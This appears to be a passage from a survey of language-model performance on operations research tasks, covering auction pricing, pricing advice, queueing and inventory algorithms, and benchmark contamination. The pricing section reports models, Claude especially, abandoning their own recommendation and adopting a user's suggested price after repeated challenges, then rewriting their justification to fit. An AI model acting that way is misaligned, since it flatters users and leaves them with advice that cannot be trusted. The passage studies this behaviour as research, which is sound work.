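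If the agent wins every round, the specialist's margin falls to $1 and the hindsight profit falls to $0.80 a round. If the agent gives up on the customer, the specialist keeps winning and raises its margin to around $10, where the other two specialists start to compete. The hindsight profit is then about $9.80 a round, all of which counts as the agent's regret. A weak agent's efficiency therefore falls both because it earns less and because the hindsight profit it is measured against is higher.

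Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the default Opus 4.6 depends on this effect. When Ahmed and colleagues scored every model against the same typical rival bids, Opus 4.6 led with 0.293 to Gemini's 0.276. Neither ranking is firm, because the two original scores differ by only 0.015 and their standard errors are nearly 0.05.

Holding the rivals fixed makes the models comparable but doesn't measure their distance from the optimum. A merchant that looks ahead would account for the rivals' reactions. Suppose the A specialist's margin is $9. The agent wins the customer for two rounds, earning $8.80 and then $8.30 as the specialist lowers its margin by about $0.50 a round. In the third round, the agent deliberately bids too high, so the specialist wins and raises its margin by about $1, and the cycle starts again. If the agent can judge the specialist's margin accurately, it earns about $5.70 a round,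 compared with $0.80 for an agent that wins every round at the highest possible price.

Regret efficiency ranks these two agents in the wrong order. The one earning $0.80 a round scores 100%, while the one earning $5.70 scores about 69%, because its deliberate losses count as regret. Regret should instead be measured against the best policy, allowing for how rivals would have responded to it, which theorists call policy regret. Ahmed and colleagues cite this idea, but their calculation takes the rivals' bids as given. Bazaar gives the exact best bid in each auction, but the best policy for the whole game is still unknown.

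Such cycles matter in one of their smaller tests, where the specialists can serve two-thirds of the customers at a lower cost than the agent, so the agent has to exploit the specialists' price rises to win those customers. The leading models ranked in a different order in this test, with Gemini 3.1 Pro making $297, GPT-5.4 at high effort $234 and Opus 4.6 $202, over only three runs each.

#### Are the models good learners?

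Part of the gap to the hindsight profit comes from having to learn what 24 customers want. Ahmed and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms in the same market, which gives some idea of how large that part is. The better one, Thompson sampling, tracks how good each option seems and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. With separate estimates for each customer, it made $1,426, more than six of the eleven models made at their default settings.

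Thompson sampling is a weak baseline here because it uses only whether it won or lost, while the models also see the winning product and price. A merchant that loses to an offer of feature A alone can infer something about what the customer likes and how good an offer it has to beat. An algorithm that used this information would probably have earned more. A model that earned less than Thompson sampling was clearly learning or pricing badly, but one that earned twice as much was not necessarily close to the best that a learner could do.

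The test also had half of the customers swap their preferences for two of the features between rounds 31 and 40, without telling the agent. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, raising their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points. On the changed customers, both ended about 19 points below their earlier peaks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its own. The models' notes show that they noticed the losses within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new theory of what the customer wanted and made further adjustments only within that theory. Thompson sampling recovered in about 30 rounds, while the best models took no more than 15.

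Newer models were not always better at pricing. At default settings, Opus 4.7 did worse than both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Models have advanced since these tests, but GPT-6.1 Sol still had pricing losses in AutoVend.

### A price suggested in the prompt

Many firms ask a language model for pricing advice rather than letting it set prices. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models had to price a new organic cotton T-shirt, given a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60%, the cost of winning a customer, and the price ranges of cheap, premium and luxury competitors. When the prompt suggested no price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

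The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that someone had suggested a particular price. They tested eight prices, from $10, which is below cost, to $1,000, and attributed each to one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey and another language model. In a separate test, the model answered first and then received a challenge that began "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and repeated the suggestion. If the model kept its answer, it received up to four more challenges.

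This table gives the average answer when the suggestion was in the original prompt and the share of conversations in which the model had adopted the exact price by the end of the challenges. Both measures combine all seven sources.

| Suggested to Claude | Claude's average answer | Claude adopted it when challenged | Suggested to GPT | GPT's average answer | GPT adopted it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
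| None | $64 | – | None | $57 | – |
| $10 | $63 | 13% | $10 | $52 | 0% |
| $30 | $59 | 99.5% | $26 | $49 | 4% |
| $52 | $58 | 100% | $47 | $52 | 69% |
| $65 | $64 | 100% | $58 | $61 | 93% |
| $78 | $70 | 100% | $70 | $68 | 68% |
| $100 | $69 | 99% | $90 | $75 | 11% |
| $160 | $69 | 83% | $160 | $70 | 0% |
| $1,000 | $64 | 0% | $1,000 | $63 | 0% |

Nobody can calculate how much profit these shifts would lose, because the brief has no demand curve and supports a range of sensible prices. If the agent had the curve from the start, the loss could be calculated. Suppose the best price is $60 and someone suggests $78. Moving 45% of the way to the suggestion, as Claude did when the suggestion was $78, would lose about $66 of a $1,600 daily profit, and adopting $78 would lose $324. Any movement toward the suggestion would be a mistake, because the agent could already work out the best price from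 the curve.

For the T-shirt, some movement is reasonable. The model has no sales data, and a consultant or a manager may know something about the market that the brief leaves out. A standard way to combine two estimates is to move from your own toward the other by the fraction

own variance / (own variance + variance of the other estimate)

where the variances measure how unreliable each estimate is. If the two are equally reliable, the adviser should move halfway. Claude moved 59% of the way to $78 when the suggestion came from McKinsey and 36% when it came from an intern. It moved only 5% of the way to $160 and hardly reacted to $10 or $1,000. This is roughly how a sensible adviser would treat advice of varying quality.

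GPT's answers are harder to defend. It moved nearly 90% of the way to a suggested price of $70, whoever suggested it. Moving that far toward an intern's suggestion makes sense only if GPT treats the intern's estimate as several times more reliable than its own. When the intern suggested $58, GPT's own median price, its average answer rose by $6 to $63, further from the suggestion than before. An adviser's agreement is normally a reason to be more confident in a price, not to raise it.

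The formula also predicts that a model with a vaguer brief should move further toward the suggested price, because its own estimate is less reliable. Cohen and Hage-Youssef replaced exact costs with ranges in one version of the brief and removed the target margin and the cost of winning a customer in another. The suggested prices influenced the models about as much as before, which suggests that the models were not weighing the suggestion against the strength of their own evidence.

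The clearest evidence of a mistake is that Claude's answer depended on when the user suggested a price. When the prompt included a suggested price of $100 from the start, Claude almost never recommended exactly $100, and its average answer was $69. When the user instead challenged Claude's answer with the same suggestion, Claude switched to exactly $100 in 64% of conversations after one challenge and in 99% by the end. The brief was the same in both cases. A challenge shows that the user has doubts, which may deserve a little weight, but repeating it gives no new reason to think that $100 is right. An adviser asked for the best price should give about the same answer whatever order the facts arrive in, so this inconsistency is irrational even though nobody knows the best price.

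Claude's explanations changed along with its prices. In one conversation, it recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. When the user said an intern had suggested $160, Claude switched to $160 and argued that the same shirt belonged among luxury basics.

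## How close do models come in queueing and other problems when they can write code?

Models that can write and run code come much closer to the optimum than agents that choose each order or price themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.01% of the lowest possible cost on seven small queueing problems and within 0.15% on six stock problems. Most of the evidence comes from Baek, who had models solve individual problems and write algorithms for classes of problems.

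Baek compared four models: GPT-5.1 (November 2025), GPT-5.4 (March 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). The problems come from published collections and include 34 stock problems, 13 queueing networks and 3,393 problems about which products to offer. Each prompt states the problem in exact mathematical terms and gives no hint about how to solve it. The model can run Python on a laptop for up to an hour in total, in at most 50 calls, without commercial optimisation software. Solving any one product problem can take at most 15 minutes.

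The main results use one answer per prompt, and Baek asked again only if the returned code was defective. The baseline is the best method in the papers that supplied the problems, which is exactly optimal for seven of the networks and 12 of the stock problems.

### Three kinds of queueing network

In a queueing network, a job that finishes at one server may join the queue for another. Every time a job arrives or finishes, the policy determines which queue each server works on next. The goal is to minimise the average cost of all the jobs in the system.

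*Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) illustrates its model with the criss-cross network, a standard example with two servers, A and B. Some jobs need only A, and others need A and then B. The c-mu rule gives both kinds the same priority at A, because they have the same hourly holding cost and A works equally fast on each.

The order in which A serves its jobs still matters, and a good policy for A has to take B's workload into account. Suppose A takes exactly half an hour per job and B takes an hour. One A-only job and two jobs that need both servers are waiting at A. If B is idle, A should do a two-server job first, then the A-only job, then the other two-server job. The three jobs then spend a total of 5 hours in the system, compared with 5.5 if A starts with the A-only job. But if B still has an hour of work left on an earlier job, A should start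 with the A-only job. The total for the four jobs, including the one at B, is then 6.5 hours, compared with 7 for the other order.

The N-model has two servers and two kinds of job. Expensive jobs cost 3 per hour in the system and cheap ones cost 1. One server, the specialist, does only expensive jobs, at a rate of one per hour. The other, the helper, does one cheap job or half an expensive job per hour. Under the c-mu rule, the helper puts expensive jobs first, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 1 × 1.

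In Baek's instance, this rule would make the queue of cheap jobs grow without limit. On average, 1.235 expensive jobs and 0.38 cheap ones arrive per hour. The helper would take so many expensive jobs that the specialist would be idle about 12.5% of the time. The specialist would then finish 0.875 expensive jobs per hour and leave 0.36 to the helper, which would need 72% of its time for them. The cheap jobs would need another 38%, for a total of 110%. The two servers can handle all the work if the helper stays with the cheap jobs until the expensive queue is long.

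In a reentrant line, jobs return to servers they have already visited. The smallest one tested has two servers and six queues, and some of its jobs go through both servers twice. The largest has seven servers and 21 queues. Even if each queue could hold only ten jobs, it would have more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for dynamic programming. Baek therefore compared the models with policies published in 2022 by Dai and Gluzman, who had trained a separate policy for each network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in simulation.

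### How GPT-5.6 Sol did

This table gives the extra cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's policies, in percent, relative to the exact optimum for the criss-cross network and the N-model, and relative to the trained policies for the reentrant lines. A negative number means that the model's policy had a lower cost than the trained policy.

| Network | Solving one network | Writing for one kind of network | Writing for all networks |
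|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross, light traffic (two instances) | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.8 and +3.9 |
| Criss-cross, medium traffic (two instances) | 0.0 | 0.0 | +13.7 and +22.2 |
| Criss-cross, heavy traffic (two instances) | +0.001 | +0.006 and +0.002 | +22.9 and +82.7 |
| N-model | 0.0 | +0.003 | +98.2 |
| Reentrant line, 6 queues | −1.9 | +1.1 | +9.5 |
| Reentrant line, 9 queues | −8.6 | −6.5 | +6.7 |
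| Reentrant line, 12 queues | −8.7 | −8.5 | +4.4 |
| Reentrant line, 15 queues | +0.5 | −6.3 | +2.0 |
| Reentrant line, 18 queues | −16.6 | −9.8 | −2.7 |
| Reentrant line, 21 queues | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

For the small networks, the model wrote algorithms to compute the optimum using a dynamic program that ignores extremely long queues.

On the reentrant lines, negative numbers mean the model beat the best known policies, but nobody knows how far either is from the optimum. The result also varies a little by chance. When Baek repeated the writing prompt ten times, the resulting algorithms had average costs 1.4% to 5.0% below those of the trained policies. The algorithm in the table averages 5.0% below, at the good end of that range.

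The reentrant-line algorithm gives every queue a score and sends each server to its highest-scoring queue. It is a variant of the established maximum pressure rule, whose basic version multiplies a queue's service speed by its length minus the length of the queue it feeds. Suppose a server does two jobs an hour from either of two queues. One holds six jobs and feeds a queue of five, so its score is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The other holds three jobs that leave the system after service, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The server works on the shorter queue, because moving jobs into another long queue achieves little.

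GPT-5.6 Sol's version adds a weight and a fixed bonus for each queue, counts the next queue at a discount, and chooses these numbers by simulation. Baek compared it with a weighted version of maximum pressure that Dai and Lin published in 2005. After careful tuning, the average costs of the two differed by at most 0.25%. Tuning made a much larger difference, cutting the cost of the basic rule by 42% on the smallest network and 76% on the largest. The model's contribution was to pick a suitable known rule and set its numbers well.

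### Where the written algorithms failed

When a single prompt covered every network with up to seven servers and 21 queues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a generic scoring rule (last column of the first table). The rule did tolerably on the reentrant lines but nearly doubled the minimum cost on the N-model. On the criss-cross networks, its gap grew from about 3% in light traffic to as much as 83% in heavy traffic.

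The algorithm could have checked the size of each network and computed the optimum for the small ones, as the model's narrower algorithms did in about 30 seconds. So the model could have avoided this failure, but it used a poor method for a broad request. A firm that asked for a general scheduling program could receive such a rule without warning, and would not notice the loss if it tested the program only in light traffic.

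Older models failed more often. This table gives the average extra cost, in percent, for each kind of network, with the same comparisons as before.

| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, criss-cross | +0.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Solving, N-model | +4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Solving, reentrant line | −1.4 | −4.3 | −9.0 | −5.5 |
| Writing, criss-cross | +8.4 | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
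| Writing, N-model | no limit | +0.3 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Writing, reentrant line | +5.8 | +2.6 | +0.2 | −5.0 |

"No limit" means that GPT-5.1's algorithm produced policies under which the queues keep growing, as they would under the c-mu rule, so the average cost has no upper limit. GPT-5.1 came within 4.1% of the optimum when it solved that one network directly. The models differ much less when they solve problems directly than when they write algorithms, and Claude Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at solving the reentrant lines.

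### Stock problems and the rule the model wrote

The hardest stock-management test with a known optimum is the lost-sales problem with delivery delays. Baek computed the optimum for six instances, with delays of two to four periods. This table shows the percentage by which each model's cost exceeds the optimum.

| Model | Solving, average | Solving, worst | Writing, average | Writing, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
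| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 | 8.18 | 42.91 | 79.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.53 | 3.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The worst-case gap of 0.07% probably comes from Baek's use of simulation to measure a policy's cost, not from an error by the models. Three of the models have exactly the same gaps on all six instances when solving, and some of those gaps are slightly negative, so they almost certainly found the same optimal policy.

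Baek did not compute the optimum for longer delays. At delays of five and six periods, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution and both of Claude Fable 5's policies have the same cost to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which suggests that they reached the optimum there too. If so, the algorithm that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the whole class is within 0.2% of the optimum. Claude Fable 5's algorithm does worse at delays of seven periods or more, where its costs match those of a simple rule that caps the size of each order.

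GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm forecasts how much stock will be left just before the new order arrives. It then orders

T − m + k × s

where T is a target, m is the average of the leftover stock, s is its standard deviation, and k sets how much extra to order when the forecast is uncertain. The order can't be negative or exceed the instance's limit. The algorithm finds T and k by simulation, which takes about three seconds per instance.

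The two soup shops described earlier show why this works. By the time today's order arrives, the shop with 10 tins on the shelf will have none left, and the shop with 10 tins due tomorrow will have 5. With a target of 5, the formula gives the best order for each shop, which is 5 tins for the first and none for the second. An ordinary base-stock rule uses only the total of 10, so it gives both shops the same order.

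This, too, extends a known idea. In 2024, Van Jaarsveld and Arts analysed a rule that uses the target and the average leftover stock but not the term for uncertainty. Baek tuned both versions on all 19 instances with fixed delays, and the uncertainty term lowered the cost every time, by 0.45% on average. The paper that supplied the stock problems had not tested the 2024 rule, so part of the model's lead over that paper's methods comes from an existing idea.

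GPT-5.6 Sol took much less time than the reinforcement learning in that paper, though. It wrote its algorithm in ten minutes, while the reinforcement learning involved testing about 250 combinations of training settings, each of which took about 24 hours of processor time.

An algorithm can also beat a published method and still fall well short of the best possible result. In two problems with a warehouse and ten stores, no optimum is known. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an algorithm that cost 10% to 12% less than the published rule, which counts as a success. But when the same model solved each problem directly, it found policies that cost 22% to 24% less than that rule. The written algorithm therefore cost at least 13% more than necessary in one problem and at least 17% more in the other.

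### Choosing which products to offer

A shop can earn less by adding a product to its range. Suppose each customer is equally likely to buy any product on offer or nothing. If the shop offers only a $10 product, half the customers buy it and the shop earns $5 per customer. If it adds a $4 product, a third of customers buy each product and the shop earns about $4.67. The best range is hard to find when there are 200 products and 25 groups of customers with different tastes, because there are 2²⁰⁰ possible ranges.

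In one collection of 628 such problems, every model except GPT-5.1 wrote an algorithm that found the best range every time. None of the published quick methods did so. But Baek noticed that the products in every problem fall into only two types, and that each group of customers finds products of the same type equally appealing. The shop should therefore offer the most expensive products of each type first, which leaves only the number of each type to choose. With 200 products, there are at most 101 × 101, or 10,201, answers to check.

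The prompts did not mention the two types, and GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm does not look for them. It tries many starting ranges and improves each by adding, dropping and swapping products. Its perfect score shows that this search works on these problems, but it might not always find the best range in harder ones.

Published results can also contain errors. In 27 cases, the revenue reported for a commercial-style exact method was higher than the true maximum, so Baek excluded those numbers. Using them as the benchmark would have scored an optimal answer as slightly below optimal.

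GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms also matched the best published method to within 0.1% on all 2,765 problems of the other two kinds. In repeated runs, however, three of the 100 algorithms it wrote across all problem classes were still defective after Baek's rerun rule was applied, and all three were for choosing products.

### Taking the code tool away

Baek then set the computing budget to zero, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to write its answer without running anything. This table gives the average extra cost of the algorithms it wrote, in percent. For the stock problem, the baseline is the best tuned published rule at delays of five to ten periods. The other baselines are the same as before.

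| Class of problems | With the code tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| N-model | 0.0 | +9.7 |
| Reentrant line | −5.0 | +2.4 |
| Lost sales, long delays | −3.2 | −3.0 |

The algorithms for choosing products also did as well as before. Losing the tool made so little difference because Baek ran the code that the models returned, so an algorithm could use a dynamic program that the model hadn't run itself.

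Removing the tool hurt solving much more. Without it, five of the six policies for long delays were simple formulas. They cost 3.5% to 13% more than the best tuned rule and at least 6% more than the policies the model had found with the tool. The prompt allowed the returned code to spend up to 30 seconds on setup calculations, so the model could have returned the same kind of self-tuning program that it wrote for the whole class, but it didn't.

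#### Do tools remove the biases?

When choosing quantities themselves, GPT-4 barely changed its newsvendor orders after the unit cost tripled, and Gemini 3 Flash held about the same stock whether leftover units cost little or a lot. A program that tunes its orders by simulation includes these costs in its calculation, so it can't ignore them. The simplest explanation for the models' errors is that they often know a good method but don't carry it out when they choose each quantity directly.

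The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than GPT-4, and Baek's prompts gave the exact distribution of demand, while Gemini had to estimate it as it went along. Nobody has asked one model to solve an instance and also to act on the same instance, with and without a code tool. That comparison would show how much of the error comes from not doing the calculation.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, come closer to separating what a model knows from how well it chooses. In a simulated coding task where the true probabilities were known, they asked a model to estimate them and gave its estimates to an ordinary optimisation program. The program's decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities. The model did worse when it made the decisions itself, even though its estimates were good enough to choose well.

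Vatsa and Eiers also computed a policy for InventoryBench once and ran it without a model. It beat every published method, including those in which a model placed or adjusted the orders. They acknowledge that they separated test data from development less strictly there than in their main experiment, on customer support. In that experiment, Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, solved 29% of the tasks on its own and 96% when a precomputed policy made the routine decisions. Describing the policy in the prompt helped less than having a program carry it out.

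### Letting a model search for better rules

Other researchers have a model propose ordering rules over many rounds and leave the arithmetic to a program. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3 propose the form of a rule, while a solver chose its numbers and returned the results to the model. Across 30 lost-sales problems, the best rules cost 17.5% less than a tuned base-stock rule after one round and 30.0% less after ten. A version without the solver did much worse. The base-stock rule is a weak benchmark, because such rules are known to do badly in this problem. In one of Baek's instances, with an eight-period delay, just capping order size lowers the base-stock cost by 9%. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write ordering rules and rewarded it only when a rule beat every standard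 one on the same problem. Their system adopts a new rule only if tests on past demand show with statistical confidence that it is safe. It beat standard readable rules in 83% of comparisons on artificial data and 67% on real retail data. Starting from the capped base-stock rule, it also found better versions for several kinds of demand. Neither study's main results measure the distance from an exact optimum.

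### Who has tested a model running a queue?

Baek's models designed queueing policies but never ran a queue. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) reports that models did about as well as human experts on homework and qualifying-exam problems, but those problems test knowledge, not repeated decisions. The largest gap in the evidence on queues is that no preprint posted by late 2026 appears to have had a language model decide, one state at a time, whom to admit or serve in a queue with a known optimum.

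In the closest study, *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) had four small, fast chat models control traffic lights in a simulation. Every five seconds for half an hour of simulated traffic, the models chose which cars got a green light, using a prompt that listed the queue and the longest wait for each option. At a simple crossing, average waits were between 3.3 and 3.9 seconds under the four models, 4.2 under a policy trained by reinforcement learning and 6.0 under the maximum pressure policy. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the shortest waits, also got the fewest cars through, so it isn't clear that it was the best controller.

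On a map of three real junctions, GLM 5.3 Flash matched maximum pressure at about 1 second, while DeepSeek averaged 37 seconds because of very bad runs. The researchers used only three random traffic patterns per network. Nobody knows the optimum for any of them, so the results rank the controllers but don't show how much waiting a perfect one could have avoided.

The researchers also tested two "decision models", which pick an option without writing any text. Their results depended heavily on how the prompt laid out the queues. When it listed them lane by lane, the average waits at the simple crossing were about 300 and 410 seconds. When it grouped the same lanes by green light, both averages fell to about 4 seconds. A test that used only one layout could have made these models look much better or much worse than they would with the other.

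Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, had OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 choose which job to start next on a simulated supercomputer. The prompt asked for fairness, speed, high use of the machines and many finished jobs, and the models often balanced these goals well compared with simple rules such as first come, first served. But the prompt didn't say how much each goal counts, so there is no single best schedule. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the jobs arrive at random or all at once. If they all arrive at once, the task is to schedule a fixed list, not to manage a queue.

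Naor's toll problem, with the same reward, waiting cost and speed of service as before, would make a simple test of how a model acts. A tester could ask the model whether to admit the next customer when a given number are already present, for each number from zero to six. With four arrivals an hour, the best policy admits a customer only when the server is free, which gives customers as a group a net gain of 3.2 per hour. A model that admits anyone who would personally benefit lets people in until five are present, which cuts the net gain by 90%, to about 0.33 per hour.

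## Can a model score well because it has seen the problem before?

A model that admitted the right customers to Naor's queue might have worked out the best limit on queue length itself or recalled the method for finding it, which Naor published in 1969. Contamination is the presence of a test's problems, answers or published results in a model's training data. Classic OR problems are especially prone to it because researchers have printed the same few examples, with solutions, for decades.

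### Four things the training data may contain

In one newsvendor problem, each unit sells for 12 and costs either 3 or 9. The training data may contain the formula for the critical fractile, or this exact instance, with the same price, costs and range of demand. They may also contain the answers, 225 and 75, or the average orders of people who took the test, about 177 and 134.

A model can score perfectly on this instance by memorising 225 and 75, but that won't help it find the best order at other prices and costs, as knowing the formula would. Seeing an instance without its answer can still help, because the model may have read which methods do well on that set of problems.

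Remembering what people did lowers a model's score. A model that repeated the students' average orders would fall short of the best profit on both products, even if it could calculate the best orders. A tester would mistake this imitation for poor reasoning.

### A prompt that copies a published experiment

The prompt in *Large Language Newsvendor* closely follows its source. This table compares the prompt with Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment and with the instructions that Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012) gave to students and managers.

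| Detail | *Large Language Newsvendor* | Schweitzer and Cachon | Bolton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "wodgets" | "wodgets" | a generic product |
| Currency | francs | francs | talers |
| Price | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cost | 3 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 3 |
| Demand | 1 to 300 | 1 to 300 | 1 to 100 |

The rare word "wodgets" and the demand range of 1 to 300 together point to one paper, by Schweitzer and Cachon, which gives the best orders, 225 and 75, in the same passage as these details. The version with 900 units added to demand also comes from that paper, along with its best orders. The price of 12 and cost of 3 would not identify the source, because several experiments use them. The francs wouldn't either, since the instructions for *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* also use francs.

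Unlike the original, the prompt begins by telling the model that it is taking part in a "newsvendor decision experiment". Schweitzer and Cachon write that their program described an inventory problem. The word "newsvendor" could remind a model of the formula, and "experiment" of how people behave in such studies, so the two words may have opposite effects on its orders.

The models don't seem to have copied their answers from the paper, though. Without the formula, none of them ordered 225 and 75, and none cut its order for the expensive product nearly as much as the students did. GPT-4 also ordered almost the same quantities when demand followed a bell curve, a version that Schweitzer and Cachon never ran.

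The researchers suggest a broader influence, which they call "corpus-based heuristics". They propose that models absorb habits, such as ordering near the average, from human writing without remembering any one experiment. That may be right, but their experiment can't tell it apart from a failure to do the calculation. Running the same problem with different details, such as tins of paint priced in euros, would at least show whether the borrowed wording matters.

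### When is knowing the formula cheating?

A human buyer who knows the critical fractile isn't cheating. Anyone who has taken a course on the newsvendor problem has access to the formula, and using it is part of the skill. Schweitzer and Cachon's trained students had spent a two-hour class on the problem and knew it would be on their final exam, but they were still biased.

Whether already knowing the formula inflates a model's score depends on what the score is meant to predict. A shop that wants good orders doesn't care whether the model derived the formula or read it somewhere. The formula will still work when the shop's prices differ from the textbook's, but a memorised answer of 225 won't. If the score is meant to predict how the model would handle a problem that no textbook covers, knowing the formula inflates it, just as memorising the answer does.

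*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes between seeing a type of task and seeing the test items. A model that has seen three school maths questions of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern. Learning the pattern is useful, since someone who has solved 10,000 newsvendor problems would make a good newsvendor, but it is weak evidence of reasoning.

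Baek accepts that the two can't be fully separated for algorithm design, since nobody can test a current model trained without the OR literature. We don't yet know whether models could do as well on a class of problems with no literature.

### New numbers and new words

The easiest test is to change the numbers. If the price is 20, the cost is 7, leftovers are worthless and demand is uniform between 0 and 400, the critical fractile is 13/20 and the best order is 260. Ordering 260 rules out a memorized answer but not a memorized formula.

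Changing the story while keeping the numbers tests whether the model depends on familiar wording. The result is harder to interpret, because wording affects decisions for other reasons. In Kremer and colleagues' experiment, people chose better when the options had neutral labels, even though they had no published answers to remember. The direction of the change helps identify the cause. If a model orders closer to 225 when the product is called a wodget, it has probably seen the solution, and if it orders closer to 177, it may have seen the students' results.

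### Changed rules

A stronger test changes the problem so that the familiar formula gives the wrong answer, for example by making leftover units worth half their cost. With a cost of 9, each unsold unit then loses 4.5 instead of 9, while each extra sale still earns 3. The critical fractile is 3/(3 + 4.5), or 0.4, so the best order rises from 75 to 120. With a cost of 3, the fractile is 9/(9 + 1.5), or about 0.857, and the best order rises from 225 to 257.

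Anyone who uses the short formula, (p − c)/p, which assumes leftovers are worthless, will still order 75 and 225. The general formula, which includes a resale value, is also in textbooks and in Schweitzer and Cachon's paper, so this test shows only whether the model picks the right formula.

Suppose instead that leftovers are worthless again and each unit costs 3, but the shop can buy any missing units from a neighbour for 5 each after it sees demand. A missing unit then costs 2 extra and an unsold one costs 3, so the fractile is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, and the best order is 120. The selling price of 12 no longer affects the answer because the shop serves every customer. The short formula still gives 225, which is above average demand, while the best order is below it.

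| Change | Cost | Best order | Order from the short formula | Expected profit lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Leftovers keep half their cost | 3 | 257 | 225 | 18 |
| Leftovers keep half their cost | 9 | 120 | 75 | 25 |
| Missing units available at 5 | 3 | 120 | 225 | 92 |

The loss of 18 in the second row is less than 2% of the best possible profit. Profit alone would barely show the mistake, so the tester should look at the orders.

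A wrong answer to a changed problem doesn't prove contamination, because the new problem may simply be harder. The pattern of wrong answers helps distinguish the two explanations. If a model orders 225 in the neighbour version run after run, it is using the old solution. If its orders are scattered between 100 and 250, the new problem is more likely too hard for it. A tester can also add a detail that shouldn't affect the order, such as a daily rent of 200, and check that the order stays the same.

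### Instances that nobody has published

New operations problems with known optima are easier to produce than new questions for most other tests. Experts need weeks to write and check a new set of maths competition questions, but a computer can instantly draw a new price, cost and demand range and calculate the best order from the formula. For harder stock problems, dynamic programming finds the answer in seconds. Fish and colleagues generate their buying, scheduling and pricing tasks this way, partly to avoid contamination.

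Keeping a fixed set of problems secret is a weaker protection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems, and warns that such a set can still leak into training data over time. One remedy is to keep replacing the problems, as LiveCodeBench does by collecting programming problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. An OR tester can draw new instances for every run.

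Randomly generated instances can still be too regular, like the published product problems with only two types of product. If every problem from a generator shares such a pattern, a model can exploit it without having seen any of the instances.

### Asking the model what it remembers

A tester can also probe a model's memory directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) does this for published studies that a model is meant to re-analyse. The researchers gave the model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. If the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, they flagged the study as possibly contaminated. Their results were largely the same after this check.

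Another method is to hide part of a question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removes one option from multiple-choice questions and asks the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing option correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on three older sets. They still guessed correctly on a few of the new questions, which they can't have seen, and the researchers suspect that the models inferred the missing option from patterns among the others. The new questions therefore show how many correct guesses to expect without contamination.

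For the newsvendor problem, the tester could describe wodgets that cost 3 francs and sell for 12, leave out the demand range, and ask the model to fill it in. The model would be unlikely to guess "1 to 300" by luck.

Mistakes in published work can help detect memorization, because a model that calculates won't reproduce them. Schweitzer and Cachon report that the students' average order for the cheap product has an expected profit of 644, but their prices and demand give 966. If a model is asked to calculate this profit and answers 644, it is almost certainly repeating the paper.

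These probes can detect memorization but can't rule it out. A model may fail to recall a paper on request, yet the paper's wording may still affect its answers. Even if a model can recite a paper, it may still do the calculation.

### Searching the training data

The developers of a few models have published the training data, so anyone can search it for the test. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares the output of open models, including OLMo 3, with their training data. Many of the long matches the researchers inspected were code, licence notices or repetitive loops, so someone has to read a long match before counting it as proof of a leaked test.

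OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't search it for wodgets. Even a successful search would show only that the text was present, not that the model learned it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) mixed small amounts of benchmark material into the training data of a small open model, which had almost completely forgotten it by the end of training. The paper also found that repetition greatly raises the risk that a model leaks private text. The newsvendor formula appears in many courses and papers, so a model is far more likely to retain it than a table of instances that appeared once in an appendix.

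### Baek's algorithms on new problems

GPT-5.6 Sol got its near-optimal results on published instances, and Baek can't rule out that the instances, their solutions or comparisons of methods were in the training data. As a check, Baek took the algorithms the models had already written for whole classes of problems and ran them unchanged on new instances.

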